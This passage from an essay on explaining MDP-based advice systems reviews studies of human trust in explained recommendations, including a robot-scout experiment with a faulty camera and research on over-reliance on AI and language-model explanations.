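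"Why" explanations led to better understanding and stronger feelings of trust. "Why not" explanations led to less understanding than "why" explanations, though participants still performed adequately. This is somewhat surprising, since Khan's students had repeatedly asked why the program had not recommended the courses they preferred. Those students already had an alternative in mind, which may have made the answer more useful to them than to someone watching an unfamiliar system.

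Even someone who passes such a test and can predict a program's decisions perfectly may not know which decisions are wrong. For example, a student could learn that a course-advising program always recommends the course with the highest pass rate, but not notice that one of the rates is five years out of date.

### A robot with a faulty camera

The experiment closest to policy explanation came at the end of the period. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, had people search a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot used a partially observable MDP because its sensors could not determine for certain whether a building was dangerous. At each of eight buildings, it combined readings from a chemical sensor, a camera and a microphone, then declared the building safe or dangerous.

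The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on or take off. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without it died in the simulation and had to restart the search of the town. Each participant carried out three missions with the same robot. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that sometimes missed gunmen, so it occasionally declared a dangerous building safe. When participants entered a building, they found out whether the robot had been right.

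All the robots announced their conclusion. Some added a confidence level, such as 78%, and some added what their three sensors had detected. A companion paper, *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (2016), also covers a version that reported only the chemical sensor and the camera. It appears to use the same data for the other groups, so it is not a separate confirmation. With the faulty robot, the results were:

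| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability, 1 to 7 | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Reported understanding, 1 to 7 | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |

The three-sensor and confidence explanations significantly improved trust, reported understanding, decisions and mission outcomes. They did not significantly change how often people followed the robot, so measuring compliance alone would not have revealed the benefit.

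The averages also allow a rough estimate of how well people told right recommendations from wrong ones. Let e be the share of recommendations that were wrong, which Wang and colleagues give as 16.7%. Let a be the share of right recommendations that people followed, and b the share of wrong ones. A decision was correct if the participant followed right advice or rejected wrong advice, so:

Recommendations followed = (1 − e) · a + e · b

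Correct decisions = (1 − e) · a + e · (1 − b)

Solving these two equations for each group gives:

| | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (a) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong advice followed (b) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

People given a confidence level followed more of the right advice and about half as much of the wrong advice, which is the pattern of well-founded trust. The estimates are approximate because people who died repeated the search, which may have changed the share of wrong recommendations they received.

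The two-sensor explanation failed because knowing that the faulty camera had detected no one did not help the participant decide. The camera never raised a false alarm, but it sometimes missed a gunman. The microphone gave her separate evidence, so if it picked up a hostile conversation when the camera detected no one, she had a reason to put on the gear. The confidence level also helped, because conflicting readings lowered it.

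The robot's confidence was useful only because its model included a source of evidence that could contradict the camera. If the designers had wrongly modeled the camera as nearly perfect, the robot might have reported 95% confidence in the same mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that they could build a robot that overestimates its sensors' accuracy, but their experiment did not include one.

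The trust ratings are harder to interpret. People who saw confidence levels rated the faulty robot's ability at 6.15 and the perfect robot's at 6.18. From these ratings alone, they seem to have overtrusted a robot that was wrong one time in six, yet they rejected most of its wrong advice. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants trusted it more because the explanations made it more useful, but were more concerned that people who saw only a percentage felt they understood how the robot made decisions, even though these people could not have known that its camera needed repair.

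Explanations made no significant difference with the robot that was always right. Participants made correct decisions 93.4% of the time without an explanation, 93.0% with the three-sensor explanation and 87.8% with the confidence-level explanation. The drop for confidence levels could be due to chance, but when a robot is always right, any doubt its message raises can only lead users to reject good advice.

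One weakness of the experiment is that its most important comparison is between people recruited at different times. According to the companion paper, the researchers tested the groups with no explanation and with two sensors first, then added the other explanations in a second round. Also, everyone whose data were incomplete had been in a group that received explanations, so the remaining members of those groups may have been more patient than average. Of the 25 people assigned to the faulty robot with confidence levels, 19 remained. Even if the missing six had made only 72% of their decisions correctly, like people without explanations, the group's figure would still have been about 87%.

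The participants also faced an easier problem than a student choosing courses. Whether to wear the gear depended almost entirely on whether the building in front of them was dangerous, so the explanations only had to convey the robot's evidence about the current danger, not the effect of an action several steps later. The robot's software could also generate sentences about the likelihood of outcomes and the trade-off between safety and time, but the experiment did not test these separately.

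### What the studies of MDP explanations measured

If all the advice in an experiment is right, following it and deciding correctly are the same thing. Wang's perfect robot illustrates this, since its figures for recommendations followed and for correct decisions are identical in every group. To learn whether explanations help people reject bad advice, researchers have to include some. The main studies of MDP explanations differ on this point:

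| Study | Participants | Main measures | Deliberately wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizalde and colleagues | 10 potential operators | Attempts needed once the explanations had stopped | No |
| Khan and colleagues | 37 students | Reported understanding, belief and changes of mind | No |
| Mattei and colleagues | 205 students and advisers | Opinions of printed advice | No |
| Wang and colleagues | 140 people online | Trust, compliance and correct decisions | Yes |
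| Sukkerd and colleagues | 99 people online | Judgments of whether a route was the best one | Yes |

The studies before Wang's therefore cannot show whether users' trust was well founded. Wang's robot had the right goals but gave wrong advice because of a bad sensor. Sukkerd's robot had correct information about the routes, and its advice was wrong when it had the wrong priorities. Neither study tested errors in transition probabilities, which are likely in a model estimated from student records.

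Khan's program can justify only actions that are optimal in its model, so a researcher testing whether advisers notice such errors would have to put the mistake into the model itself. She could raise the chance of passing a hard course from 0.5 to 0.9, recompute the policy and show advisers the new recommendations with their explanations. An adviser might object if the explanation showed the 0.9, but might not notice the mistake if the explanation combined that number with other probabilities into one chance of graduating.

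User preferences were still a common measure in 2025 and 2026, including in the studies by Nashed and colleagues and by Admoni. Preferences can help a designer choose between two accurate explanations, but users may also prefer a fluent explanation that makes a bad recommendation harder to question.

### Over-reliance on newer AI systems

Machine-learning researchers later found the same problem with other kinds of advice. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The system's help improved people's results, but explanations did not improve those results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendations, whether right or wrong.

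In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI system. They relied less on its wrong answers when the explanation made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze themselves. A student has no way to check a 0.79 chance of passing six electives that is comparable to seeing whether a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall.

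In their 2025 review, *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti examined 35 studies of people's tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They concluded that explanations meant to reduce this tendency can reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals, if they are too technical, too demanding or misleading.

Language models make the problem more common because they can add a plausible explanation to almost any answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether correct or incorrect. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model provided sources or its explanation contradicted itself. Like the microphone in Wang's experiment, sources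 and contradictions gave users a way to check the answer.
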